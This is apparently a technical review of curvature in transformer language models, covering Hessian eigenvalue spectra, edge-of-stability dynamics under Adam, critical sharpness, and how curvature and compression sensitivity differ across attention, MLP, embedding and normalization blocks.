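After the head, the eigenvalues follow a power law, with an exponent of about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. Between ranks 10⁵ and 10⁷, they therefore fall by a factor of about 83 in the Gauss-Newton matrix and about 20 in the Hessian. This decay is slow enough for the tail to contribute substantially to the trace. With an exponent of 0.96, the eigenvalues from rank 10⁶ to 10⁷ add up to about 10% more than those from 10⁵ to 10⁶, because there are ten times as many of them and they are only about nine times smaller on average.

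The exponent for the Hessian is less reliable, because its negative eigenvalues widen the error bands. Some difference between the two matrices is still plausible, since the Hessian also includes the remainder. The largest eigenvalues of the raw matrices always agree, and the tails of their spectra agree best at batch size 1,024.

The exponent of 0.96 is close to the earlier estimate of s near 1 and to the one-over-rank decline in the output Fisher metric. Token probabilities can't explain the tail as directly as they explain that decline, because the vocabulary has only 8,192 tokens and the exponent describes eigenvalues beyond rank 10⁵.

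Meterez and colleagues were most surprised by how little the tail depends on the training setup. They multiplied each spectrum by a constant so that all matched at rank 10⁶. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, the curves then coincided from rank 10⁵ to 10⁷ at all three batch sizes, with or without Adam's preconditioner.

Preconditioning could have changed the tail's slope. By a theorem of Alexander Ostrowski, it multiplies the eigenvalue at each rank by a factor between 1/(largest divisor) and 1/(smallest divisor). Adam's divisors can differ by many orders of magnitude, so these bounds allow a large change. Perhaps each tail eigenvector mixes so many parameters that only an average of their divisors matters. Preconditioning would then move the whole tail up or down without changing its slope.

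The stable exponent also casts doubt on the claim that the power law predicts generalization. Meterez and colleagues found little change in the spectra between the 50% and 100% checkpoints, although the model was still improving, so the exponent could not have predicted that improvement. Tang and colleagues may have used a different feature of the spectrum, such as the slope among the largest eigenvalues, but the slope of the deep tail does not seem to be a good predictor.

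Meterez and colleagues also measured how the tail eigenvectors are spread across the model's parameters. An eigenvector's squared entries add up to one, so the sum over one type of block is that block type's share of the eigenvector. In the tail, each share is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, as it would be for a random vector. For standard layer sizes, this means about 30% each for the MLP's up and down matrices, 7.5% for each of the four attention matrices, and 5% each for the embedding and unembedding.

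The measurement shows where tail curvature lies on average, but not whether individual tail eigenvectors are local or spread across the network. With 1,200 Ritz values for 168 million eigenvalues, each Ritz value represents 140,000 eigenvalues on average, and its vector is a random mixture of all their eigenvectors. The mixture could have the same shares even if each eigenvector were confined to a single block.

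### Beyond rank ten million

The ranks from 10⁵ to 10⁷ include only 6% of the eigenvalues. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) examined smaller eigenvalues by retraining the same kind of model with a batch size of 64 and running Lanczos on its preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix to a depth of 9,400.

Many ghost eigenvalues appeared. A check at depth 4,600 found 2,261 pairs of near-duplicates among the 3,377 Ritz values above a tenth of the largest eigenvalue, and none below that level. Numerical precision was a bigger concern. In 32-bit arithmetic, the matrix-vector products failed to add up correctly, with an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the largest eigenvalue, which was larger than the smallest eigenvalues to be measured. The measurement therefore used 64-bit arithmetic, which reduced the error to about 10⁻¹¹.

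Halder and colleagues estimated the share of eigenvalues below each threshold z with a smooth count, in which an eigenvalue λ counts as (z/(λ + z))². About half of the eigenvalues were below 4 × 10⁻⁷ of the largest, which is smaller than a run of depth 1,200 can resolve. About 22% were below 3 × 10⁻⁸.

The power law with exponent 0.96 can't continue to the end of the spectrum. If it did, the smallest eigenvalue would be about half the median, but more than a fifth of the eigenvalues are less than a tenth of the median. The curve must therefore bend downward somewhere after rank 10⁷.

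Halder and colleagues found a second power law near zero. The share of eigenvalues below a threshold is roughly proportional to the threshold to the power 0.30, so lowering the threshold tenfold only halves the share. This exponent describes how the spectrum approaches zero from above, so we can't compare it directly with 0.96, which describes how the spectrum declines from its largest eigenvalues.

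Comparing two smooth counts that weight the eigenvalues differently can test whether the share falls faster than any power of the threshold. If it did, the slope of one count would approach twice the slope of the other. The ratio of the slopes was 1.47 at a threshold of 10⁻⁵ of the largest eigenvalue and fell to between 1.01 and 1.06 at the smallest threshold, as expected for a power law with a small exponent.

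The value of 0.30 is tentative. The range that Halder and colleagues consider reliable spans only a factor of about 16, and the measured slope changes across much of it. They also used one million tokens. Meterez and colleagues showed that 10 million were enough for the part of the tail they measured, but the smallest eigenvalues may be more sensitive to the sample.

### Negative eigenvalues in the MLP

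Meterez and colleagues found that the preconditioned Hessian had negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as the largest positive ones at batch size 64, and much larger at batch size 1,024. The eigenvectors for these negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the MLP's up matrix. At batch size 1,024, the eigenvectors for the extreme positive eigenvalues did too.

This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that most of the negative eigenvalues disappear during training. They measured the raw Hessian, and preconditioning can greatly enlarge the negative eigenvalues that remain. For example, a direction with a raw curvature of −10⁻⁶ has a preconditioned curvature of −0.01 if the divisor is 10⁻⁴, and −100 if the divisor is 10⁻⁸, the value of Adam's constant ε in these runs.

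Meterez and colleagues suggest that nearly dead neurons make the divisors this small. A dead neuron is inactive for every input, so the weights that feed into it, one row of the up matrix, get no gradient. If a neuron is nearly dead, Adam's average of the squared gradients for these weights shrinks toward zero, and dividing by its square root exaggerates any remaining curvature. Similarly, a rare token's embedding gets no gradient until the token appears again, and by then its divisor may be tiny.

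Meterez and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. When they tested the stability of training with fixed divisors, they had to remove the 1% of sequences with the most extreme preconditioned curvature, because otherwise nearly every setting diverged after a single spike. They traced the extreme curvature to rare tokens or dead neurons.

But for the hypothesis to hold, the divisor must also shrink faster than the curvature. A rarely active neuron contributes little to the loss, so its raw curvature should be small too, and the ratio of curvature to divisor need not grow. One could test the hypothesis directly by checking whether the extreme eigenvectors fall on the rows of rarely active neurons, or by raising ε and seeing whether the outliers shrink.

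### One model size, architecture and optimizer

Meterez and colleagues list the fixed model size, architecture and optimizer as limitations. They expect that other optimizers, especially those that use curvature, may affect the exponents. The match across batch sizes and checkpoints suggests that the tail is not specific to one training run, but it can't show whether the exponent changes with the number of layers or parameters.

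Measurements on larger models have so far used too few Lanczos steps to resolve a tail. Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues in an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, using 10 Lanczos steps and no reorthogonalization.

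## What sets the largest eigenvalues during training?

The tail of the spectrum kept almost the same shape at all the batch sizes that Meterez and colleagues tested. The largest eigenvalues vary much more, partly because they depend on the learning rate η, which scales each training step. Training at a given learning rate is stable only up to a certain curvature. In many networks, the sharpness (the largest Hessian eigenvalue) rises to about that limit during training and then stays there.

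### The stability limit

Suppose the loss is ½λx², with a single parameter x and curvature λ. Gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts ηλx at each step, which multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. The parameter approaches the minimum at zero only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires λ < 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19 the factor is −0.9, so x jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets 10% closer each time. At a curvature of 21 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is about 117 times as far from the minimum as at the start.

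A quadratic loss with many parameters splits into separate one-parameter problems, one along each eigenvector of the Hessian. If no eigenvalue is negative, stability depends only on the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient on the whole training set. The sharpness, or largest Hessian eigenvalue, tended to rise during training, which they call progressive sharpening. When it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, it hovered at or just above that value, which they call the edge of stability. In this regime, the loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

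On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges when the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Real networks can avoid this because their curvature changes as the parameters move. A simple example is the two-parameter model with loss ½(ab − 1)². It has a minimum wherever ab = 1, with sharpness a² + b², which is 2 at a = b = 1 and 4.25 at a = 2, b = 0.5. With η = 0.5 the limit is 4, so gradient descent can't settle at the second point. If it starts nearby, ab swings around 1 by growing amounts. But each step also multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so larger swings move the parameters faster toward flatter minima, where a and b are more equal. The swings die out once the sharpness is below 4. Damian, Nichani and Lee proposed in 2022 that oscillation along the steepest direction similarly pushes the parameters of real networks toward lower sharpness, which offsets progressive sharpening.

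The sharpness doesn't always reach the stability limit during training. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image classifiers with ten optimizers and a wide range of learning rates. The sharpness ended below its initial value at the lowest learning rates and above it at intermediate ones. In both ranges, it was nearly the same for all the optimizers after an adjustment for how strongly each one scales the gradient. The sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate only at the highest learning rates, where its level also depended on the optimizer. These experiments did not include language models or Adam.

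### The limit under Adam

Under Adam, the relevant curvature is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian. Adam also uses momentum, stepping along a running average of gradients, m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, usually with β₁ = 0.9. At the stability limit, the displacement x from the minimum and the gradient both change sign at every step without growing or shrinking. Averaging shrinks this alternating gradient by a factor of (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), or 1/19 for β₁ = 0.9. The curvature can therefore be 19 times larger before training diverges, which raises the limit from 2/η to 38/η. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) derives the same condition from the recurrence for x.

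The limit matches observations of full-batch training. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that the preconditioned sharpness typically settles at 38/η, while the raw sharpness usually keeps rising. Adam can keep moving into steeper regions because its divisors adapt to compensate. *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021) had already reported that the preconditioned sharpness follows the learning rate during warm-up, the early period in which the learning rate increases. The threshold 2/η fitted those data poorly, and the plots instead show a line at 40/η, close to the value predicted when momentum is taken into account.

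### Critical sharpness

Sharpness is difficult to track in a large language model because measuring it takes many Hessian-vector products, and fast attention software often lacks the second derivatives they require. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead use critical sharpness, which requires only evaluating the loss. It equals 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss.

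The search for η_c doubles or halves an initial guess until it finds one learning rate that lowers the loss and another that raises it. It then repeatedly halves the interval between them until its ends differ by less than about 6%. Because η_c usually changes little between training steps, the previous value is a good initial guess, and the search takes only 5 or 6 forward passes.

If the loss is quadratic, the step changes it by −ηΔᵀg + ½η²ΔᵀHΔ, where g is the gradient. This becomes positive when η exceeds 2Δᵀg/(ΔᵀHΔ), so the critical sharpness is ΔᵀHΔ/(Δᵀg). For gradient descent Δ equals g, and we get

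critical sharpness = Σᵢ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ²,

where cᵢ is the component of the gradient along the i-th eigenvector. This is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. It is also the first number, α₁, that a Lanczos run produces when it starts from the gradient. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 10, 1, 1 and 0, a gradient with equal components along all four eigenvectors gives a critical sharpness of 3, although the sharpness is 10. The two agree only if the gradient lies entirely along the steepest direction. For Adam, a similar formula holds approximately with the preconditioned Hessian.

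Kalra and colleagues compared the two measures in GPT-style transformers with about 100 million parameters, trained at three learning rates. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed at the stability limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the learning rate decayed at the end. (Weight decay lowers the limit, but by far less than 1% with typical settings.) The critical sharpness followed the same pattern but oscillated below the limit, as one would expect of an average. The two measures agreed less closely in a small image classifier trained with full-batch gradient descent. There the sharpness rose gradually, while the critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to the limit.

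They then measured critical sharpness in public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model trained in two stages, first on 4 trillion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a more selective mix. Critical sharpness fell quickly early in training and then rose through the rest of both stages. We would expect this from the stability limit, because the learning rate was falling for almost all of that time.

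The OLMo-2 results show a rising trend, but not how close the original run was to its limit. Kalra and colleagues used batches about 60 times smaller than the original run's, which changes the limit, and they rebuilt Adam's averages over 100 steps because they didn't have the originals. Critical sharpness is also a weighted average, so it can rise even if the eigenvalues don't change, when more of the gradient shifts to steep directions.

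### How small batches change the limit

The limit 2/η assumes that the curvature is the same at every step, but with small batches it varies from one batch to the next. Suppose the curvature measured on a batch of B examples has mean λ and variance s²/B. Averaged over batches, a step multiplies x² by (1 − ηλ)² + η²s²/B. This is less than 1 if

η(λ + s²/(λB)) < 2.

With large batches, the second term vanishes and the condition is λ < 2/η again. With small batches, the second term dominates and the condition becomes η/B < 2λ/s². Noise then causes the instability, and doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the condition unchanged. Training can become unstable at a sharpness far below 2/η. For example, with λ = 1, s² = 100 and B = 1, the largest stable learning rate is about 0.02. This makes 2/η about 100, so the sharpness is about 1% of the full-batch limit.

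Meterez and colleagues tested which kind of instability their transformer was closer to. From each checkpoint, they trained on the quadratic approximation of the loss for 10% of the token budget, with Adam's divisors frozen. They multiplied the original learning rate and batch size by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, and ran each of the 25 combinations with ten random orders of the data. At batch size 1, only 15 combinations were possible because the batch could not be smaller. They counted a run as divergent if its loss reached 100.

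The original settings were sometimes unstable, but halving the learning rate always made them stable. Most of training was within a factor of two of the stability boundary. At batch sizes 1 and 64, the boundary followed a line of constant η/B, so noise caused the instability. At batch size 1,024 with a cosine schedule, the boundary depended only on the learning rate, as in full-batch training. With a constant learning rate, the run at batch size 1,024 was close to both the noise limit and the full-batch limit.

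In a few cases, halving both the learning rate and the batch size made a stable setting unstable, which the condition above rules out. The average of x² can be misleading because rare, extreme runs can dominate it. For example, if each step multiplies x by either 0 or −2 with equal probability, the average of x² doubles at every step, although almost every run soon reaches zero and stays there.

### Does the edge disappear at small batch sizes?

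In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with small batches were not at the edge of stability for most of training. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. The abstract of an earlier workshop version reports the same pattern in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

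The study used the full Hessian, whose negative eigenvalues make the quadratic approximation diverge at every learning rate. In a direction with curvature −κ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηκ, which is always greater than 1. The study therefore added a penalty that raises every preconditioned eigenvalue by the size of the most negative one. It then simulated 50 training steps (25 for the larger models) at several learning rates to find the lowest one that diverged. If that rate was within 10% of the actual learning rate, the checkpoint was counted as at the edge of stability.

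In each of the three larger models, 17 to 19 of 30 checkpoints met this criterion at the lowest learning rates tested. The batch size experiments used only the 43-million-parameter model. With 512 or 1,024 sequences per batch, that model was near the edge for most of training. With 256 sequences, it was near the edge only at the first checkpoints, and after step 3,600 training did not diverge at any learning rate tested.

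Meterez and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the simulations. Fifty steps with 256 sequences of 1,024 tokens cover about 13 million tokens. Their own tests covered about 300 million tokens, or roughly 4,600 steps at batch size 64. A slow instability could easily go unnoticed in 50 steps. If the displacement grows by 1% per step, it increases by a factor of only 1.6 in 50 steps and takes almost 1,200 steps to grow by a factor of 100,000.

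This explanation is plausible, but the definitions also differ. A run that would diverge at 1.5 times its actual learning rate is within a factor of two of instability but fails the 10% criterion of Cai and colleagues, so the two studies could have different results even for the same run. Longer simulations of the 256-sequence run would show how much of the difference in results comes from the number of steps.

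The two studies also found different amounts of negative curvature. In Cai and colleagues' measurements, the most negative eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian was less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one at most checkpoints with moderate learning rates. In Meterez and colleagues' model, the most negative eigenvalue was at least as large in magnitude as the largest positive one at batch sizes 64 and 1,024. One possible reason is that Cai and colleagues removed sequences with rare tokens before measuring the curvature, and the preconditioner's divisors for those tokens are tiny.

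### Comparing spectra from different runs

The largest eigenvalues depend on the training settings as well as the architecture and the data. If we train the same model twice with Adam and large batches, at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, and both runs reach the edge of stability, their preconditioned sharpness will be about 38,000 and 19,000. The twofold difference would be due to the learning rate, not the architecture or the data. Stated learning rates may not be comparable between papers either. In the experiments by Meterez and colleagues, a learning rate of 1 corresponds to about 0.001 in a standard setup because they used per-layer multipliers.

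When the learning rate decays, the limit on the curvature rises, and the curvature may not have time to reach it. After Cai and colleagues abruptly cut the learning rate to 30% of its previous value, none of the learning rates they tried made training diverge at 35 of the 41 later checkpoints. The curvature at a final checkpoint may therefore be far below its limit, even if it was at the limit in the middle of the same run.

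The same problem affects any quantity divided by the largest eigenvalue. If a higher learning rate halves the sharpness and leaves the trace unchanged, the effective rank doubles, although nearly all of the spectrum is the same. The share of eigenvalues below a millionth of the largest also changes. The slope of the tail is safer to compare, because it doesn't depend on the largest eigenvalue.

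## How much does curvature differ between attention, MLP, embedding and normalization parameters?

A whole-model spectrum may not show large differences between parameter blocks. Researchers have compared blocks by the shapes of their spectra, by the average curvature of their parameters, and by how much a model's predictions worsen when one block is compressed. The same blocks can rank differently on these measures, since a block with low average curvature can still have a few directions of very high curvature.

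### The spectrum of each block

The claim that transformer blocks have very different spectra comes from Zhang and colleagues, who examined individual blocks after finding that whole-model spectra looked alike. They treated each weight matrix as a separate block, so a layer's query and key matrices count as two. They ran stochastic Lanczos quadrature on each block, with a depth of 100 and ten probes. They compared transformers, including BERT, GPT-2 and the image classifier ViT-base, with two convolutional image networks, ResNet18 and VGG16.

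Zhang and colleagues found that before training, BERT's embedding, attention and MLP blocks had clearly different spectra, while the four VGG16 layers they plotted had similar ones. To summarize each model in one number, they averaged the Jensen-Shannon distance between the spectra of every pair of blocks. This distance measures how much two distributions differ.

| Model | Average distance between blocks |
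|---|---|
| ResNet18 and VGG16 | about 0.1 each |
| GPT-2, after pretraining | 18.84 |
| MLP-Mixer | 34.90 |
| BERT | 53.38 |
| GPT-2 | 83.23 |
| ViT-base | 286.41 |

All the values except the one for pretrained GPT-2 were measured before training. Block heterogeneity does not require attention, since it also appears in MLP-Mixer, an image network made of MLPs without attention.

Most of these numbers can't be Jensen-Shannon distances in the usual sense. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two densities p and q with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

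JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m).

If p and q don't overlap at all, m is half of p wherever p is positive and half of q wherever q is positive, so both KL terms equal ln 2. This is the largest possible value, about 0.69. The distance is the square root of the divergence, so it can't exceed about 0.83. (With base-2 logarithms, both limits are 1.)

Zhang and colleagues don't explain the units. One way to get such large values is to evaluate the densities on a grid and add up the terms without multiplying by the grid spacing. With a spacing of 0.001, the largest possible divergence would be about 693. This explanation is only a guess, but if it is right, the values depend on the grid as well as the spectra, so values computed on different grids for two models aren't strictly comparable.

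Two other choices affect the distances. Zhang and colleagues smoothed each spectrum with a bell curve and chose its width by eye. A narrower curve makes two spectra overlap less, which increases the distance between them. They also divided each plotted spectrum by its tenth-largest eigenvalue, but they don't say whether they did this before computing the distances. If they didn't, two blocks whose spectra differ only in scale would count as different.

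The average distance changes substantially when it is measured with less compute. With a depth of 10, one probe, half of the blocks and a much smaller batch, it rose from 53 to 98.8 for BERT and more than tripled to 0.36 for ResNet18. Given changes of this size, the difference between BERT at 53 and GPT-2 at 83 is too small to trust. The gap between the transformers and the convolutional networks is much larger, with BERT's value more than 100 times ResNet18's in both measurements.

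Zhang and colleagues measured only some of the blocks. In GPT-2, they measured the embedding, the output layer, and the attention and MLP blocks of layers 1, 4, 8 and 12. They left out the normalization parameters in all three transformers. The distances mostly reflect large eigenvalues. The spectra are roughly symmetric about zero before training, so a depth of 100 may not resolve eigenvalues below about 1% of the largest.

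Heterogeneity seems to shrink with training. GPT-2's average distance fell from 83.23 to 18.84 after pretraining on 25 billion tokens. However, the second measurement used instruction-following data instead of web text, so some of the drop may come from the change in data. ViT-base also became less heterogeneous during training. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that this is common.

The remaining differences are large. Pretrained GPT-2's value is almost 200 times that of the convolutional networks. Zhang's (2026) doctoral thesis summary, *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, still describes "strong block heterogeneity" alongside the structure that the Hessian develops during training.

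### Average curvature per parameter

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training*, estimated the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and averaged it over each type of block. These averages show which type of block has higher curvature, which the distance between two spectra doesn't. They estimated the diagonal by squaring a batch gradient computed with sampled next tokens. They grouped parameters more coarsely than Zhang and colleagues, combining query with key matrices, value with output matrices, and all the MLP matrices, and pooling each group across layers.

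They call the average "sharpness", but it is not the largest eigenvalue. An ordinary average of a block's diagonal entries would equal the block's average eigenvalue.

From lowest to highest average curvature, the order was:

embedding ≪ query-key < MLP < value-output ≪ normalization.

Wang and colleagues found this order in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and a model with 237 million parameters that uses the LLaMA architecture. They trained both on web text for 50,000 steps. The order appeared during the 1,000-step learning-rate warm-up and then persisted. When they averaged by layer instead of by block type, they found no clear trend across the LLaMA model's eight layers.

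The study also includes models with up to 1.1 billion parameters, but only to test learning rates based on this order. The curvature measurements come from the two smaller models.

A block's share of the total curvature, or trace, depends on its parameter count as well as its average curvature. GPT-2 has 25 normalization layers with 768 weights each, or 19,200 of its 124 million parameters. Even if their average curvature were 100 times that of the other parameters, they would add only about 1.5% to the trace. The embedding has nearly a third of the parameters, so it can contribute substantially despite its low average.

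The main text defines a block's average as its trace divided by its number of parameters, but according to the appendix, the reported values are averages of logarithms, which makes them geometric means. A geometric mean gives very small entries much more influence than an ordinary mean does. For diagonal entries of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, the ordinary mean is 0.337 and the geometric mean is 0.01. A block in which most entries are tiny and a few are large will therefore rank lower than it would by its ordinary mean. This matters most for the embedding, whose entries have by far the widest spread.

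### How the embedding can be flat on average and steep in some directions

Wang and colleagues attribute this spread to token frequency. A rare token's embedding gets no gradient from most of the text, so its average curvature over the data is small. A common token's embedding affects many predictions and can have much higher curvature.

A simple calculation shows how far the embedding's largest eigenvalue could exceed its average curvature. In ordinary text, a token's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the diagonal entries for the token at rank k all equal 1/k. The average entry is then about 0.00023, and the largest is 1. The largest eigenvalue is at least as big as the largest diagonal entry, because no direction, including the axis of a single parameter, has more curvature than the top eigenvector. The embedding's largest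 eigenvalue would therefore be at least about 4,400 times its average diagonal entry. With the geometric mean, which Wang and colleagues used, the average would be about four times lower still.

Interactions between parameters can make the largest eigenvalue bigger still. If a block has a million parameters and every entry of its Hessian is 10⁻⁶, the largest eigenvalue is 1, and its eigenvector corresponds to moving all the parameters together. The average diagonal entry would also be 10⁻⁶ if all million eigenvalues were 10⁻⁶.

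The unembedding, for example, has large eigenvalues in only a small part of the block. In the transformer of Meterez and colleagues, the eigenvectors of the roughly 8,000 largest eigenvalues lie mostly in this matrix at small and medium batch sizes. The matrix has about 8.4 million parameters, so those eigenvectors span at most about one in 1,000 of its independent directions. If the large eigenvalues were all 1 and the rest were zero, the block's average eigenvalue would be about 0.001.

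The embedding and unembedding are separate matrices in that model, so its large unembedding eigenvalues don't conflict with a flat embedding. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. Each row then also gets a gradient from the softmax at every position, but this gradient is small for tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so the contrast between common and rare tokens remains.

### Sensitivity to compression

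In *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026) compared curvature with the damage that compression causes in four open language models: OPT-350M, Qwen2-0.5B, OLMo2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B.

One curvature approximation takes the gradient for all the weights in one or more transformer layers and reshapes it into a single, roughly square matrix. The average outer product of such gradients equals a sum of Kronecker products. The method keeps the first few terms of this sum, then replaces the diagonal with its exact values. Unlike layer-by-layer K-FAC, it includes the curvature between different weight matrices.

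The approximation is coarse. On a network with 8,000 parameters, small enough to compute the true Hessian, 16 terms accounted for 42% of the sum of its squared entries, and a single term accounted for 18%. Yusupov and colleagues used a single term in their timing tests on language models, and they consider one term enough to reveal the structure. They also used the empirical Fisher with one gradient per batch, and the timing tests used 20 batches, so the matrix being approximated had a rank of at most 20. These approximations may show where curvature is high, but they can't show the shape of a block's spectrum.

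The compression tests measure damage directly, so they don't depend on the approximation. Yusupov and colleagues compressed one type of matrix at a time, in all layers except the first three and the last three, by either rounding the weights to 4-bit precision or setting half of them to zero. They then measured the increase in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on Wikipedia text and divided it by the number of compressed parameters.

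By this measure, the value matrix was the most sensitive in all four models when half of the weights were removed. It was also the most sensitive to rounding, except in OLMo2-1B, where the MLP's down matrix came first. The approximate Fisher matrices show a similar pattern, with the highest values in the value matrix for OPT and in the down matrix for OLMo2. The plot for Qwen labels the query, key and value matrices as a single group, so readers can't check the value matrix separately.

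Dividing by the number of parameters favors small matrices. If two matrices cause the same damage but one is ten times smaller, the smaller one scores ten times higher. This matters for the Qwen models, whose value projections are very small compared with their MLP matrices. Yusupov and colleagues suggest that this effect may also explain why the value projection and the down matrix swap places in OLMo2 between the two tests.

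Another experiment in the same study gives a different ranking. Yusupov and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from one matrix type at a time and measured the drop in average accuracy on five reasoning and common-sense benchmarks, without dividing the drop by size.

| Model | Most damaging matrix | Drop (percentage points) | Drop for the value projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | MLP up | 6.8 | 1.2 |
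| Qwen2-0.5B | value | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | MLP up | 16.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MLP gate | 34.1 | 3.2 |

(The gate is a third MLP matrix, found in many recent models, that controls how strongly each neuron responds.)

Compressing the value projection did the least damage of the seven matrix types in OLMo2-1B and the second least in both OPT-350M and Qwen2.5-7B. Yusupov and colleagues interpret these results as consistent with the perplexity tests, but the agreement is weak for the value projection. Size explains only part of the difference. In OPT-350M, the up matrix has four times as many parameters as the value projection, but compressing it lowered the score more than five times as much. This comparison is noisy because the uncompressed model scored only about eight points above chance. The claim that value projections are the most sensitive therefore holds per parameter and under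 moderate compression, but not for whole matrices under heavy pruning.

### Why compression damage need not follow curvature

Compression damage depends on the size of the change as well as the curvature. If the slope of the loss is near zero and we ignore interactions between parameters, changing each parameter by dᵢ increases the loss by about

½ Σᵢ hᵢdᵢ²,

where hᵢ is the parameter's curvature. Uniform 4-bit rounding spreads 16 levels evenly over the range of a matrix's weights. If one matrix has a range three times as wide as another's, its rounding errors are about three times as large, and the loss increases nine times as much at the same curvature. Similarly, setting a weight w to zero adds about ½hᵢw², so removing a large weight in a flat direction can do more damage than removing a small one in a steep direction.

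The quadratic formula itself can fail for larger changes. The output projection had low values in the approximate Fisher matrices of all the models, but compressing it together with another matrix, especially the MLP's up matrix, noticeably increased perplexity. Yusupov and colleagues suggest that the formula's failure explains this unexpected result.

One hypothesis is that rounding the output projection's weights could disturb a few very large coordinates in the residual stream that the MLP relies on. The output projection adds its result directly to the residual stream, so rounding could have this effect even though the loss barely changes for very small changes in the weights.

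They have not tested this explanation, but they propose applying methods that remove or spread out the large coordinates before compression. The hypothesis would gain support if the output projection then became much less sensitive. A simpler possibility is that the output projection's weights have a wider range and therefore larger rounding errors, in which case the quadratic formula could still hold. Comparing rounding error sizes across matrices would test this.

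### How far the measurements agree

Evidence for high curvature in the value projection also comes from work outside compression. Wang and colleagues found higher average curvature in the value-output group than in the query-key and MLP groups. In *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025), the value matrix had the largest Hessian entries in a one-layer transformer that classified handwritten digits, both before and after training.

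However, grouping the value and output matrices may hide a difference between them. In Yusupov and colleagues' approximations, the output projection has low curvature and, for OPT, the value projection has the highest curvature. If the same is true in GPT-2, the value-output average combines a high-curvature matrix with a much flatter one. It would be easy to measure the two separately with Wang and colleagues' estimator, which needs only gradients.

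The studies also differ on how curvature varies with depth. Wang and colleagues saw no clear trend across eight layers, but in OPT-350M the approximate Fisher values were much lower in layers 20 to 22 than in layers 4 to 6 or 8 to 10. This drop might appear only in deeper models, or it might come from the OPT architecture or the use of the empirical Fisher.

There is less evidence about the normalization parameters than about the others, although they have the highest average curvature. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the spectrum of these parameters, and Yusupov and colleagues didn't compress them. But the Hessian of the normalization block is small enough to compute exactly. In GPT-2, the block has 19,200 parameters, so its Hessian would take up about 1.5 gigabytes. Computing it would require one Hessian-vector product per parameter, and standard methods could then find every eigenvalue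 without Lanczos.

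## Why do the blocks differ, and does this explain why transformers need Adam?

Researchers have traced the differences in curvature between a transformer's blocks to how attention uses its inputs, the size of each block's parameters, and the unequal frequencies of tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that these differences help explain why stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains transformers so much worse than Adam does.

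### Queries, keys and values

*What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2024) derived the exact Hessian of a single attention layer with a squared loss. A simplified version of the derivation shows why the value and query matrices behave differently.

Consider one position with input vector x, which attends to positions with input vectors xⱼ. The score of position j is xᵀW_Q W_Kᵀxⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights aⱼ that add up to one. The layer's output is W_Vᵀm, where m = Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ is the weighted average of the inputs. If we change the value matrix by a small matrix D, the output changes by

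Dᵀm.

If we change the query matrix by D instead, the scores change, then the attention weights, and the output changes by

W_Vᵀ C W_K Dᵀx/√d, with C = Σⱼ aⱼ(xⱼ − m)(xⱼ − m)ᵀ.

C is the covariance of the inputs under the attention weights. It appears because only differences between scores affect the softmax.

The change in the output therefore contains the inputs once for the value matrix and three times for the query matrix (twice in C and once in x). The Gauss-Newton matrix multiplies two such derivatives, so its value block grows with the square of the input size and its query block with the sixth power. The key matrix behaves like the query matrix. The remainder of the Hessian is zero for the value block because the output is linear in W_V. For the query block, it grows with the fifth power of the input size if we ignore the prediction error.

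Suppose that all vectors have one entry, the query weight is 0, and the key and value weights are 1. A position with input 2s that can attend to inputs 2s and 0 then attends to them equally. These inputs have average s and variance s², so the derivative of the output is s with respect to the value weight and 2s³ with respect to the query weight. With s = 0.1, the squared derivatives are 0.01 and 0.000004, so the query weight is 2,500 times flatter than the value weight. With s = 1, they are 1 and 4, so the query weight is steeper.

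In these formulas, the curvature also depends on how a head attends. If a head attends to just one position, C is zero, so the query and key matrices have no curvature, but the value matrix still has some.

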